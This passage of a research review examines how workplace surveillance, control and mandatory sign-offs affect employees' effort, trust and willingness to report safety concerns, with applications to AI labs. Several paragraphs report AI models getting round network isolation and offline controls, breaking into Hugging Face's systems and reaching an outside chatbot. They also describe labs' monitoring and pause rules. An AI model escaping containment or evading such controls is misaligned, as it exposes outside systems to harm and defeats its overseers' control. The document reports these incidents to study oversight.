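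Evidence on control by software is even less direct. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling (2025), in *Performance consequences of automated workplace control*, gave 244 agents a dull task, in which they had 90 seconds to drag up to 50 sliders to their midpoints. Agents earned 12 points per slider, but under control they earned nothing unless they reached a threshold of 4, 13 or 26 sliders, depending on the group. A human principal decided whether to apply the threshold for some agents, and an algorithm decided for others. Human control raised performance, and a higher threshold did not reduce it. Control by the algorithm did not change performance.

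Afterwards each agent received 100 points and could send any number to the principal. The experimenters tripled the points sent, and the principal decided how many to return, so sending points was a measure of trust. Agents whom a human principal had controlled were less likely to send any. A manager who looked only at the slider results would have concluded that control worked and missed the loss of trust. Voluntary reporting is probably more like the second task than the first, because a researcher who admits a mistake relies on her manager to treat her decently.

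### What people are used to

Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020), in *State Coercion and Control Aversion*, asked whether people who grew up under heavy surveillance object less to being controlled. They recruited 721 working Germans, mostly graduates in skilled jobs, to play the effort game online. Until reunification in 1990, East Germany had one of the most extensive state security services in history, while West Germany was a liberal democracy. The comparison below covers agents who had lived in only one part of the country, and "older" means born before 1980.

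| Average effort | No control | Minimum of 2 | Minimum of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older East Germans | 3.58 | 4.10 | 4.50 |
| Older West Germans | 3.86 | 3.86 | 3.79 |
| Younger East Germans | 3.33 | 3.49 | 3.63 |
| Younger West Germans | 3.07 | 3.28 | 3.57 |

Control raised the effort of older East Germans by almost a full level. Among older West Germans, the loss of motivation from being controlled cancelled the entire benefit. Younger East and West Germans hardly differed. Effort without control was similar in East and West, so the older East Germans were not less motivated to begin with.

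To measure *control aversion*, meaning a tendency to do less when controlled than when free, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer treated every free choice below the minimum as if it were the minimum. An agent who chose level 1 when free and 3 under control therefore counts as neutral, because the minimum forced the increase. One who chose 7 when free and 3 under control counts as strongly averse. By this measure West Germans were more averse than East Germans, because more of them reacted badly, not because each reacted more strongly. The difference was clear in the first five rounds but no longer significant in the last five. Only four participants in the whole study received any money, and these low stakes may have pushed the results towards those of the hypothetical game.

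Agents who expected many principals to impose a minimum reacted less negatively when theirs did. Someone who joins an AI lab knowing that it logs everything may therefore mind less than a colleague who joined before the logging began. If so, the loss of goodwill would be greatest soon after a company tightens its rules, and among its longest-serving staff. Seniority, sector, skill level and the amount of control people faced at work did not help to predict their reaction. This is evidence against the idea that highly skilled professionals are especially sensitive to control, although the sample contained few people in unskilled work for comparison.

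### Supervisors who lose trust

Monitoring can also reduce the monitor's trust in the person being monitored. Strickland (1958), in *Surveillance and Trust*, had students supervise two workers who were out of sight. Each supervisor had to check one worker much more often than the other, and both workers produced the same amount. When the supervisors could later decide whom to check, they kept checking the worker they had watched more, and they trusted him less. They had seen the other worker perform without supervision, but could not tell whether the first would have done so.

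The same could happen at a lab that logs everything. When an engineer reports that she left a safeguard off, her manager may think she came forward only because the log would have exposed her. He would then learn nothing about her honesty from the report and have no reason to relax the monitoring. Managers at companies that began monitoring because of a few thieves could come to distrust the whole staff without cause. However, Strickland's supervisors were students who spent one session with strangers, and a manager who has worked with an engineer for years has other evidence of how honest she is.

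### Small fines and weak sanctions

The fine at Israeli day-care centres that Bowles and Polanía-Reyes discuss comes from *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), a field experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini, who followed ten centres in Haifa for twenty weeks. In the fifth week, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, less than three US dollars at the time, for parents who arrived ten or more minutes late. Lateness at these centres doubled over several weeks, with no such rise at the four centres without a fine. The six centres abolished the fine in the seventeenth week, but lateness did not come back down.

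One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and now felt that they were paying for her time. Another is that parents had not known what the centre would do to habitual latecomers, and learned from the fine that it would charge them very little. The second explanation does not require any change in parents' sense of guilt, and it also explains why the lateness continued after the fine ended.

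Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999), in *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation*, looked more directly at how people understood their choice. Participants played managers in a polluting industry whose firms had agreed to limit emissions. Some faced a weak sanction for breaking the agreement, with a small fine and little chance of inspection, and others faced none. The weak sanction made people less likely to keep the agreement. Participants tended to see the choice as an ethical one when there was no sanction, but when there was one they tended to see it as a business decision and consider what cheating would cost. Once they saw it that way, a heavier sanction made them more cooperative.

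Dismissal is a far heavier penalty than 10 shekels, but a company can rarely prove that a researcher kept a doubt to herself. The threat of dismissal may therefore act like a weak penalty for withholding doubts, leading her to weigh the odds of being caught without persuading her to report.

### Field tests

Control did no visible harm in the largest of the field tests. Landry, Lange and colleagues (2011), in *Is There a 'Hidden Cost of Control' in Naturally-Occurring Markets?*, used data from nearly 3,000 households to compare ways of paying workers. The workers responded to generosity, as the laboratory results would suggest, but they worked hardest when the reward depended on what they did. However, "control" here meant conditional pay, not surveillance or a required minimum, and workers who welcome a bonus they have to earn may still resent a supervisor who reads their messages.

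A field experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for short jobs, resembled workplace rules more closely. Economists hired 693 Americans, who did not know they were in a study, to extract five pieces of information from each of 20 photographs of lacrosse matches. Workers could skip a photograph by declaring it unreadable, and they were paid a dollar regardless. They then did a second batch of 20. The economists told a randomly chosen group that the computer would count their skips in this batch, and that anyone who skipped more than eight photographs would receive nothing.

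The economists had deliberately made the rule a poor one. A lazy worker could satisfy it by calling a photograph readable and typing in nonsense, so the rule could offend people without disciplining them. The number of photographs that workers transcribed correctly fell by 5.5% relative to what the economists would otherwise have expected. The loss came from the workers who had spent longest on the first batch, whose output fell by 8.7%. Those who had spent less time on it did no worse than before. It was also concentrated in the difficult photographs:

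| Difficulty of the photographs | Change in correct transcriptions under the rule |
|---|---|
| Hardest third | Fell by 20.5% |
| Middle third | Fell by 8.3% |
| Easiest third | No significant change |

Like many workplace metrics, the rule counted something easy to count and ignored the quality of the work. Checking whether a safety test measures what it should is slow and hard to verify, much like work on the most difficult photographs. If researchers react as these workers did, monitoring would not affect routine tasks, but people would quietly stop doing the difficult checks.

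Resentment is one possible explanation, but only two of the 20 photographs were unreadable, so workers may also have read a limit of eight as permission to skip several more. The workers had known their employer for about seven minutes and could leave at any time, whereas a researcher has a career and colleagues to consider.

### From transfers to safety reports

In one respect, the transfer game makes control look better than it would in an AI lab. The principal's minimum applies to the same thing the agent would otherwise give voluntarily, so it guarantees the principal something even from agents who dislike him. A lab can require every researcher to fill in a form, but it can't guarantee honest doubts, because someone who has lost interest can write "no concerns". The replications largely confirmed that control has hidden costs, but found that these were usually smaller than its benefits.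 Where control doesn't guarantee a minimum, that benefit disappears and the hidden costs remain. The online job, in which workers could easily get round the rule, is a better guide to this situation than the original game.

In other respects the game probably exaggerates the problem. An agent who cuts her transfer keeps money that would have gone to the person who insulted her. A researcher who says nothing about a deceptive model mostly endangers its users, who did not impose the monitoring. If the agents in these games were mainly retaliating, researchers have much less reason to do the same. A researcher who is angry with her managers might even report more, because she no longer minds embarrassing them. But if control reduces people's interest in the work itself, as in Enzle and Anderson's experiment, the effect does not depend on who would be harmed by the silence.

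Agents in the transfer game also always know what would help the principal, who always welcomes it. Researchers are often unsure whether a safety concern is justified, and their reports are often unwelcome. Reporting may mean delaying a launch, accusing a friend of carelessness or admitting their own mistake. These consequences are harder to accept than losing a few units of experimental money, so even a slight loss of motivation may stop someone from reporting.

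Finally, nobody in these games can dismiss an agent, deny her a promotion or search her files because of what she gave. The experiments can therefore detect crowding out and damaged trust, but not a chilling effect. Even if a lab's staff reacted to monitoring exactly as Kosfeld and Falk's students did, the lab could still lose most of its reports to fear.

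## What workplace surveillance does to effort, rule-breaking and speaking up

Employers have recorded work electronically since the 1980s. Psychologists and economists studying how workers react have mostly measured job satisfaction, stress and output. Few have studied whether monitored staff speak up, and the evidence on this is weak.

### Small average effects

*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 233 results from 70 separate samples of workers and students. One outcome was counterproductive work behaviour, meaning deliberate conduct that breaks an employer's norms, such as loafing, wasting supplies or humiliating a colleague.

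| Outcome | Samples | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 34 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | 32 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 11 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in one measure that is associated with the other. The correlation of 0.11 between monitoring and stress means that monitoring accounts for about 1% of the variation in stress between people. In a randomly chosen pair of one monitored and one unmonitored worker, the monitored worker would be more stressed about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if monitoring made no difference.

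An effect of this size could still matter for safety reports. Suppose an AI lab monitors half its researchers, and half of all the researchers who notice a problem report it. A correlation of −0.10 between monitoring and reporting would mean that, among researchers who notice a problem, 45% of the monitored ones report it and 55% of the others do. Nobody has measured this correlation in an AI lab, and it could be larger, smaller or positive.

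Results also vary widely around the averages. Siegel and colleagues estimated that the true correlation with counterproductive behaviour has a standard deviation of 0.16 across studies. If that variation follows a bell curve, monitoring goes with less misbehaviour in roughly three settings out of ten. The average is also weak evidence that monitoring causes misbehaviour. Only one of the 11 samples came from a laboratory, and all of them relied on reports of misconduct from the workers or their colleagues. An employer with a theft problem has good reason to install cameras, and this would produce a positive correlation even if the cameras did no harm.

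*A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023) drew on more data, with 94 samples and 23,461 people. It also found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, and monitoring of every form was associated with more stress. An earlier version with 73 samples, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (2020), had found a slight gain in performance on assigned tasks (a correlation of 0.11).

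Two results in that earlier version are more relevant to voluntary reporting. Ravid and colleagues looked at "contextual performance", which covers helpful conduct beyond a person's assigned tasks, such as assisting a colleague. Across nine samples, its correlation with monitoring was −0.01, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.11. That makes a large average loss of helpfulness unlikely, at least in the kinds of jobs studied.

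The other result is that monitored workers in seven samples were slightly more motivated, with a correlation of 0.09, whereas crowding out predicts that they should be less motivated. Nearly all of these employers or experimenters were monitoring to judge performance, which weakens this as evidence against crowding out, because the workers may have wanted to score well without caring more about the work. Kalischko and Riedl (2021), in *Electronic Performance Monitoring in the Digital Workplace*, counted three studies in which monitoring raised motivation, two in which it lowered it and one in which it made no difference. Monitoring raised trust in the employer in three studies, lowered it in five and made no difference in one. These counts ignore the size and quality of the studies, but they give no sign of a reliable effect in either direction.

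### Openness, control and purpose

Ravid and colleagues also compared different forms of monitoring with one another. They called monitoring more invasive if it tracked more kinds of behaviour, singled out individuals, or left workers less control over it. The table gives correlations from the 2020 version, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Monitoring that is | Attitudes to work | Performance |
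|---|---|---|
| More open about what it records and why | 0.24 (0.10 to 0.39) | 0.10 (−0.06 to 0.25) |
| More under the worker's control | 0.24 (0.12 to 0.36) | 0.06 (−0.55 to 0.69) |
| More invasive | −0.17 (−0.25 to −0.08) | −0.22 (−0.42 to −0.01) |

These correlations with attitudes are about twice the size of the average effect of monitoring on job satisfaction, so how a company monitors its staff may matter more to them than whether it does. Each performance figure comes from three to six samples. Four of the six samples behind the −0.22 figure measured contextual performance, which suggests that invasive monitoring may reduce the voluntary help employees give, but those four samples alone were too few to establish this.

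Workers' attitudes also seemed to depend on the stated purpose of monitoring. They were worse when employers monitored to judge performance (−0.20) and slightly better when the purpose was safety or administration (0.05), though the second figure comes from only three samples. A lab might conclude that its researchers will accept logging if told that the logs protect model weights. That would fit the experimental finding that people mind control less when it seems legitimate.

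*An expanded view on electronic monitoring* (Siegel, König and Jörg, 2025) reports a survey of blue-collar workers at 29 German organisations, covering 15 kinds of monitoring. Workers who reported more monitoring also reported more stress. It made no detectable difference whether they thought the monitoring was meant to control them or to help them develop, whether their team leader consulted them, or how much influence their works council had.

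Giving monitored workers feedback may not reduce their stress. In their 2022 analysis, Siegel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.27 between monitoring and stress when the system gave workers feedback, and −0.02 when it did not. But this difference may have little to do with feedback, because all 11 samples without feedback came from laboratories, while three of the four with feedback came from real workplaces. Monitoring had no overall effect on stress in laboratories, perhaps because students doing an hour-long task have nothing at stake.

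People's reactions to monitoring also depend on who can see the data. Wolff, Niessen and colleagues gave 886 people scenarios about monitoring at work. FAU's 2025 summary of the results, *How social context can change perceptions of electronic performance monitoring*, reports that participants expected more intrusion on their privacy, felt more anxious about being judged and were less willing to accept the system when managers had access to the data. Imagined reactions are a poor guide to how many reports a lab would lose, for the reasons the unpaid version of the transfer game showed, but they are more useful for learning what people worry about. These participants worried more about their managers seeing the data than about being recorded. A company that wants logs to catch thieves could keep them with its security department, where the managers who decide on promotions can't see them.

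### Surveillance and speaking up

*Big brother is watching you* (Kensbock and Stöckmann, 2020) comes closest to the question of reporting. It surveyed 100 employees of German publishing and travel companies, two industries that digital technology has disrupted. Employees rated how much digital change they had seen at work, how keen they were to learn new skills, how often they told managers what they thought about the company, their team and their own job, and how far they felt constantly monitored through technology.

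Employees who had seen more digital change were keener to learn, and keener learners spoke up more. The first link was weaker among employees who felt more watched. Among those who felt they were watched little, each extra point of digital change on a seven-point scale went with 0.11 points more speaking up on a five-point scale, through keenness to learn. Among those who felt more watched than most, the figure was −0.02, indistinguishable from zero. The benefit disappeared at a low level of feeling watched, 2.25 out of 7.

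Kensbock and Stöckmann read this as surveillance undermining intrinsic motivation, as self-determination theory predicts. Their data fit that reading and others. Everyone answered all the questions at one sitting, so the survey cannot establish what came first. Employees whose managers welcome their opinions may both speak up more and feel less watched. The only measure of surveillance was one question about feeling watched, which may have little to do with what the company's software recorded. The survey did not measure fear of retaliation, which could account for some of the silence. Its main test was whether surveillance weakens the response to digital change, a narrower question than whether watched employees say less.

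Telling a manager what one thinks of the company is also easier than telling him, two days before a launch, that a safety test is invalid. If surveillance does discourage people from speaking up by making them less curious, an AI lab should worry most that researchers will stop following up the vague early suspicions they pursue only out of interest.

### Rule-breaking and the sense of responsibility

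Staff who feel watched may also feel less responsible for their own conduct. For *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022) first surveyed more than 100 American employees. Those who were monitored were more likely to say that they took unapproved breaks, ignored instructions, stole office equipment and deliberately worked slowly. The survey has the same weakness as the correlation of 0.09 above. It also doesn't independently support that correlation, because Siegel and colleagues included work by Thiel's team among their 11 samples.

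Their experiment is stronger evidence. Thiel and colleagues gave another 200 employees a series of tasks and told half of them that they would work under electronic surveillance. All of them had a chance to cheat, and those who believed they were under surveillance cheated more and were more likely to say that the person in charge of the surveillance was responsible for their behaviour. The effect was weaker when the experimenters treated participants respectfully and paid the reward they had promised.

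If this happened at an AI lab, a researcher who cared about safety and did not fear retaliation might still assume that catching problems was now the job of whoever reads the logs. Protecting her from retaliation or giving a speech about the mission would not change that assumption. But cheating in a short task for a stranger is very different from staying silent about a dangerous model. Participants stood to gain by cheating and hurt nobody they knew. They also reported their views on responsibility in a questionnaire, and people who have just cheated have a motive to blame someone else.

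Burbano and Chiles (2021), in *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct*, tested the combination that AI companies use, an appeal to values alongside surveillance. They hired online workers for a task in which the researchers could observe misconduct. Workers who read about the employer's social responsibility or its code of ethics misbehaved less, but most of that benefit disappeared when the employer also said it was monitoring them. Economists describe this pattern by calling incentives and conscience substitutes. A lab that recruits people by talking about safety has more of this benefit to lose than a company that never mentioned values.

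Surveillance does not always encourage misconduct. Thiel and colleagues acknowledge that it has reduced theft by restaurant workers, a case in which the employer watches for one specific act and can respond at once. A later paper, *Surveilling Employees Erodes Trust* (Thiel, McClean and colleagues, 2024), found that deviant behaviour rose and performance fell when supervisors used monitoring to control employees.

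### Who responds to monitoring

Field experiments have the advantage that people are doing their real jobs. In a 2002 study, Nagin, Rebitzer, Sanders and Taylor worked with a telephone fundraising company. Callers earned more when they won pledges, so they had a motive to record false ones. The company checked pledges by ringing donors back. For the experiment, it varied how many of the false pledges it followed up, without telling the callers.

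Many callers cheated more once they found they were getting away with it, as agency theory predicts, but a substantial number did not. Those who took advantage tended to see the employer as unfair or uncaring, according to Innovation Growth Lab. The economists also collected 156 responses to a survey on attitudes to the company. Callers who scored below the median logged 79% more bad calls, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*.

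Some employees therefore seem to stay honest out of goodwill, and others because they are monitored. The experiment offers little evidence that monitoring crowds out conscience, though. If checks had been suppressing the honest callers' conscience, those callers might have become even more honest when the checks eased, and there is no sign that they did. But the company never announced that it was checking less, so callers had no reason to take the change as a gesture of trust.

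For *Monitoring and Intrinsic Motivation* (2017), de Rochambeau offered trucking companies in Liberia free GPS trackers for randomly selected trucks. The average speed of the tracked trucks rose by 58%, with no increase in accidents or maintenance costs. Managers turned down the trackers for 35% of the selected trucks, according to PEDL, a research programme on businesses in developing countries, although agency theory alone would have led them to accept every one. They generally tracked the drivers they trusted least. Some of the better drivers reacted badly to being tracked, and VoxDev's *How monitoring workers can backfire* (2023) describes a breakdown of trust between them and their managers.

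The large average gain thus came partly from managers knowing whom to leave alone. An AI company that logs everybody can't do this. However, blanket logging singles nobody out, whereas every Liberian driver could see whose cab had a tracker. And a lab worried about spies can hardly exempt the people it trusts most, because they have access to the weights.

In *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, Belot and Schröder (2016) studied how monitoring one part of a job affects the parts that nobody monitors. They hired students to identify euro coins and checked some students' work for mistakes. Checking improved accuracy only when the penalties for mistakes were harsh, but it made students markedly less punctual whatever the penalties were. It had no effect on theft, and about one student in ten stole coins whether or not their work was checked. Belot and Schröder concluded that the students were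 retaliating against the employer for distrusting them.

Punctuality is in one way a good stand-in for voluntary reporting, because the employer valued it but did not check it. But lateness is also an easy and fairly safe way to take revenge, and the students chose it over stealing more. Keeping quiet about a problem is just as easy and even safer, though it mostly endangers users rather than the employer.

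### Hospitals that stopped monitoring

In many hospitals, doctors and nurses clean their hands on fewer than half of the occasions when they should, even though they know that clean hands prevent infections and most presumably want to protect their patients. *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai, Hofmann and Milkman, 2017) examines what happened when 71 hospital units began tracking each person's hand cleaning with radio tags. Its data cover three and a half years, making it one of the few studies of monitoring long enough to detect slow changes, and the people monitored were skilled workers with a safety duty.

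Compliance rose sharply at first, and it rose more in units that had already been doing well than in those doing badly. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes's model would predict the opposite, since it implies that monitoring does most damage to the most conscientious. Perhaps staff in the better units saw the system as help with something they already wanted to do, which would be crowding in. The gains slowly shrank over the following years while the monitoring continued.

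When several units then stopped monitoring individuals, compliance fell below its level before monitoring began. If monitoring had worked only by making people afraid of being caught, compliance should have returned to that earlier level. The larger fall suggests that staff had lost something they had before, such as the habit of reminding themselves or the feeling that hand-washing was their own responsibility. We would expect this pattern from lasting crowding out, and here it appeared among professionals whose lapses can kill people.

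The lower compliance could have other explanations. Units were not randomly assigned to stop monitoring, and a hospital may drop a monitoring system because its managers have lost interest in hygiene or because money is short, either of which could lower compliance. Staff may also have taken the removal as a sign that hand hygiene mattered less. A lab that introduces logging and later scales it back would risk sending a similar message, so it would do well to explain the reduction as carefully as the introduction.

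Siegel and colleagues left hand-hygiene studies out of their meta-analysis because cleaning one's hands is a single, well-defined act, whereas most work has many parts. Their finding that monitoring does not improve performance therefore leaves out some of monitoring's clearest successes. But the same reasoning limits how far the hospital results apply to an AI company. A sensor can detect that a nurse used the dispenser, but not that a researcher kept a doubt to herself, so a lab cannot expect the initial rise seen in the hospitals and might still suffer the later fall.

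### Truckers' hours and minibus drivers' targets

American truck drivers may drive for at most 11 hours between long rests, a limit meant to prevent crashes caused by fatigue. Many used to record their hours in paper logbooks, which they could easily falsify. To improve compliance with the limit, a federal mandate that took effect in December 2017 required most drivers to use electronic logging devices connected to the engine. Strict enforcement began the following April.

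*Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) compared large trucking companies, most of which already had electronic logging devices, with small ones that had to install them under a mandate. After the mandate, small companies' drivers broke the limits on hours much less often, but their accidents did not fall, and inspectors cited them more often for unsafe driving such as speeding. The likely reason is that the devices cut the hours drivers could work but not the distance they had to cover. The comparison is weaker than an experiment because small companies differ from large ones in other ways, but the explanation is plausible and does not involve resentment or fear.

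Minibus drivers in Nairobi reacted differently. In an experiment summarised by PEDL, Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer (2020) fitted minibuses with trackers and gave a random group of owners an app that displayed the data. Drivers there pay the owner a set sum. Owners with the app asked for a smaller sum in return for more effort and less risk-taking, and their drivers worked longer hours and drove less dangerously.

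In both cases monitoring let someone see more of what drivers were doing. The owners in Nairobi used it to relax the pressure that made drivers take risks, while the pressure on American drivers remained. If an AI company starts logging whether researchers have run every required safety test but keeps the launch date, researchers will probably run all the tests. They may also hurry through them, which would give them one more reason not to mention an odd result.

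### From call centres to research labs

Most of the people in these studies did routine work. Siegel and colleagues note that most of the research took place in laboratories or call centres, and that half of the studies date from 2009 or earlier. Some results from call centres are favourable. Bhave (2014), in *The Invisible Eye*, found that call quality was better when electronic assessments were more frequent. But a supervisor can judge a phone call in minutes, while an AI lab may not learn for months whether a researcher's worry about a model was sound.

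Monitoring seems to help performance less, or harm it more, when the task is hard. Kalischko and Riedl list seven studies that found this, and it agrees with the online experiment in which a crude rule cost the employer most on the hardest photographs. Working out why a safety test gives strange results is among the hardest kinds of office work, so monitoring may harm research staff's performance even though its average effect on performance is zero.

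Other differences, however, suggest that AI researchers may react less badly to monitoring than, for example, telemarketers whose supervisors time their toilet breaks. Employers tend to monitor jobs that already offer little variety or freedom, so some of the stress in the field studies may come from the jobs rather than the monitoring. AI researchers have more freedom to begin with. Their employers monitor them mainly to detect leaks, and Ravid and colleagues found worse attitudes where the purpose was to judge performance than where it was safety or administration. Researchers may also agree with the purpose, as did the OpenAI employees who asked for stricter limits on access.

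Unlike most call-centre workers, a researcher with a safety concern often has information that could publicly embarrass the company. Her employer can see from her logs whom she talked to and what she read before she raised it. Almost none of these studies measured whether people keep quiet because a record might later be used as evidence against them, and that may be the largest effect in a company that dismisses staff for mishandling information. Better recording cannot make up for what people leave unsaid, just as airlines record their flights automatically but still need pilots to explain what they were thinking.

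## What mandatory sign-offs do to personal responsibility

When someone must sign off on a researcher's work, that person takes on some of the responsibility for it, and the researcher may feel less responsible herself. Whether she says more or less about her doubts depends a good deal on how the company runs the approval.

### Approvals at OpenAI

OpenAI tightened its approval rules after July 2026, when models in a cybersecurity evaluation got around the controls meant to keep them offline and broke into Hugging Face's systems. It first paused much of the work in its research clusters. Staff then reviewed each workload before letting it resume, which caused "great cost and delays", according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

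The fullest description of the current rules is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), which divides a model's life into three stages. Researchers first train and test the model in an isolated environment. Employees then use it for everyday work, where it can reach the internet, internal Slack messages and the company's source code. Finally, it is released to customers. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) explains. Before employees can use a model, for example, testers check whether it tends to get around security restrictions, and they replay past coding sessions to see how it behaves.

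In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI also proposes a checkpoint within the research stage. Staff would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Ideally, this would be a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument about whether the risk is acceptable. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so reviewers do not yet have a settled standard to apply.

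Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, top management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adds a written explanation of why the remaining risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might no longer hold. It also requires more than one person to approve some access to unreleased model weights. Other developers have made similar commitments. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three companies' policies and found that all three set conditions for halting development or deployment.

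OpenAI's board committee has used its power to object. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, committee chair Zico Kolter testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that the committee had twice formally asked to delay a model and often requested more data before a final review.

### A time to object, or someone else's job

Suppose a researcher finds test questions in a model's training data two weeks before launch. If nobody has to approve the launch, she must interrupt colleagues who think the matter is closed. With a scheduled review, she can raise her doubt there without having to be brave or pushy, because the reviewers will expect objections.

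Objecting is easier still when work stops unless someone can justify continuing, because a person who is unsure doesn't have to win an argument to stop it. OpenAI adopted a rule of this kind in August. If monitoring software detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

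However, because the page goes to three teams, each may wait for another to act. On 20 September a model in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its network isolation. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff stopped the work only after two and a half hours, 日本時事新聞 reports. If the 30-minute rule covered that alert, they overran it by about two hours. There may have been a technical reason for the delay, but the rule still depends on someone to stop the work.

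Psychologists call the tendency to leave a problem to others *diffusion of responsibility*. Darley and Latané tested it in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), in which students talked over an intercom with someone who then seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else could hear, 85% reported the emergency before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. The students who did not report it were still concerned, and many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right.

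A researcher at a lab with many reviewers could stay silent for the same reason. But unlike the students, she can ask her colleagues whether anyone has raised the problem.

### How far reviewers can relax

Suppose one careful reviewer catches 80% of the faults in a lab's safety tests. If three equally careful reviewers work independently, a fault gets through only when all three miss it. The chance of that is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, so together they catch 99.2%.

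But each of the three reviewers has less reason to be careful than a reviewer working alone. Every fault a lone reviewer misses gets through. If two of the three each catch 80% of faults, the third reviewer's check matters only for the 4% that they both miss.

If all three relax until each catches only 50%, together they still catch 87.5%, which is more than the 80% one careful reviewer catches. They do worse than her only if each catches less than about 41.5%, because (1 − 0.415)³ is about 0.2. Each reviewer's catch rate can therefore fall by almost half before the extra signatures do harm.

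This assumes that the reviewers make their mistakes independently. In practice they may have read the same summary, learned the same methods or consulted the same AI assistant. If p is the share of faults each reviewer catches and r is the correlation between their errors, a simple model gives the share that three reviewers catch together as

r × p + (1 − r) × (1 − (1 − p)³)

In this model, the three act like one person for a fraction r of the faults and work independently on the rest.

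| Each reviewer catches | Three catch, r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99.2% | 95.4% | 89.6% | 80% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 80.0% | 68.8% | 50% |
| 40% | 78.4% | 70.7% | 59.2% | 40% |

Three reviewers who each catch half of the faults do no better than one careful reviewer if the correlation between their misses is as low as 0.2. If their misses are perfectly correlated, the second and third reviewers add nothing, and they give the first a reason to be less careful.

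A lab can make reviewers' judgements less correlated by having each reviewer write theirs down before seeing anyone else's. Independence also matters in automated review. OpenAI generally requires employees who use its coding assistant, Codex, to run Auto-Review, a tool that hands risky-looking actions back to the user. If Codex and Auto-Review were built on similar models, they could share blind spots.

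### Surgical checklists

The best-known test of a compulsory pause is the World Health Organization's 19-item surgical checklist. The surgical team stops before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. Team members introduce themselves by name and role, and the surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses each go through their concerns. A junior nurse who would never interrupt a surgeon therefore gets a turn to speak.

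*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested a surgical checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. Ontario then adopted it across the province, and from July 2010 its health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared results from the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist.

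| | Original trial | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | Fell from 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | Fell from 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |
| Adherence | Six selected safety steps all done for 34.2% of patients before, 56.7% after | Nearly all large community hospitals reported 99% or 100% use |

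Neither Ontario difference was statistically significant. In the original trial, deaths fell by almost half even though teams carried out all six selected steps for little more than half of their patients. Ontario's hospitals reported almost perfect use with no clear benefit. Urbach and colleagues suggest that people may use a checklist less well when they have no choice. A hospital that has to publish its completion rate has a strong reason to get the boxes ticked, but much less reason to make sure that the surgeon listens.

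Defenders of the checklist blame the way hospitals used it. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety expert at Harvard, doubted the reported compliance figures (The Hospitalist, *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*). If many teams ticked the boxes without holding the conversations, Ontario's experience is stronger evidence against the mandate than against the checklist.

Each hospital in the trial also had a local investigator in charge, support from its administrators and information about its own weak points, advantages that a province-wide policy lacks. However, 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals used an educational programme or other special effort to introduce the checklist. Early adopters, who were presumably keener, did no better than late ones, which counts against the theory that compulsion made the checklist less effective.

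The two groups of patients also differed greatly. About 61% of the Ontario operations were outpatient procedures and a fifth were on eyes, so there were fewer deaths to prevent. In the trial's high-income hospitals, deaths fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance. The Ontario data are compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, so they rule out a halving but still allow for a worthwhile benefit.

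The trial had no comparison group, so other changes at the hospitals may explain some of the improvement. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* describes a debate over whether the gains came from the checklist or the accompanying change in culture. *Surgical checklists* cites two studies in which the checklist improved safety culture among theatre staff. If those findings are right, a sign-off can make people more willing to speak up, provided the team treats it as a conversation.

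### Nurses' double checks

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020) and found too little evidence to say that double-checking reduces errors. Of the three good-quality studies, only one linked it to fewer errors.

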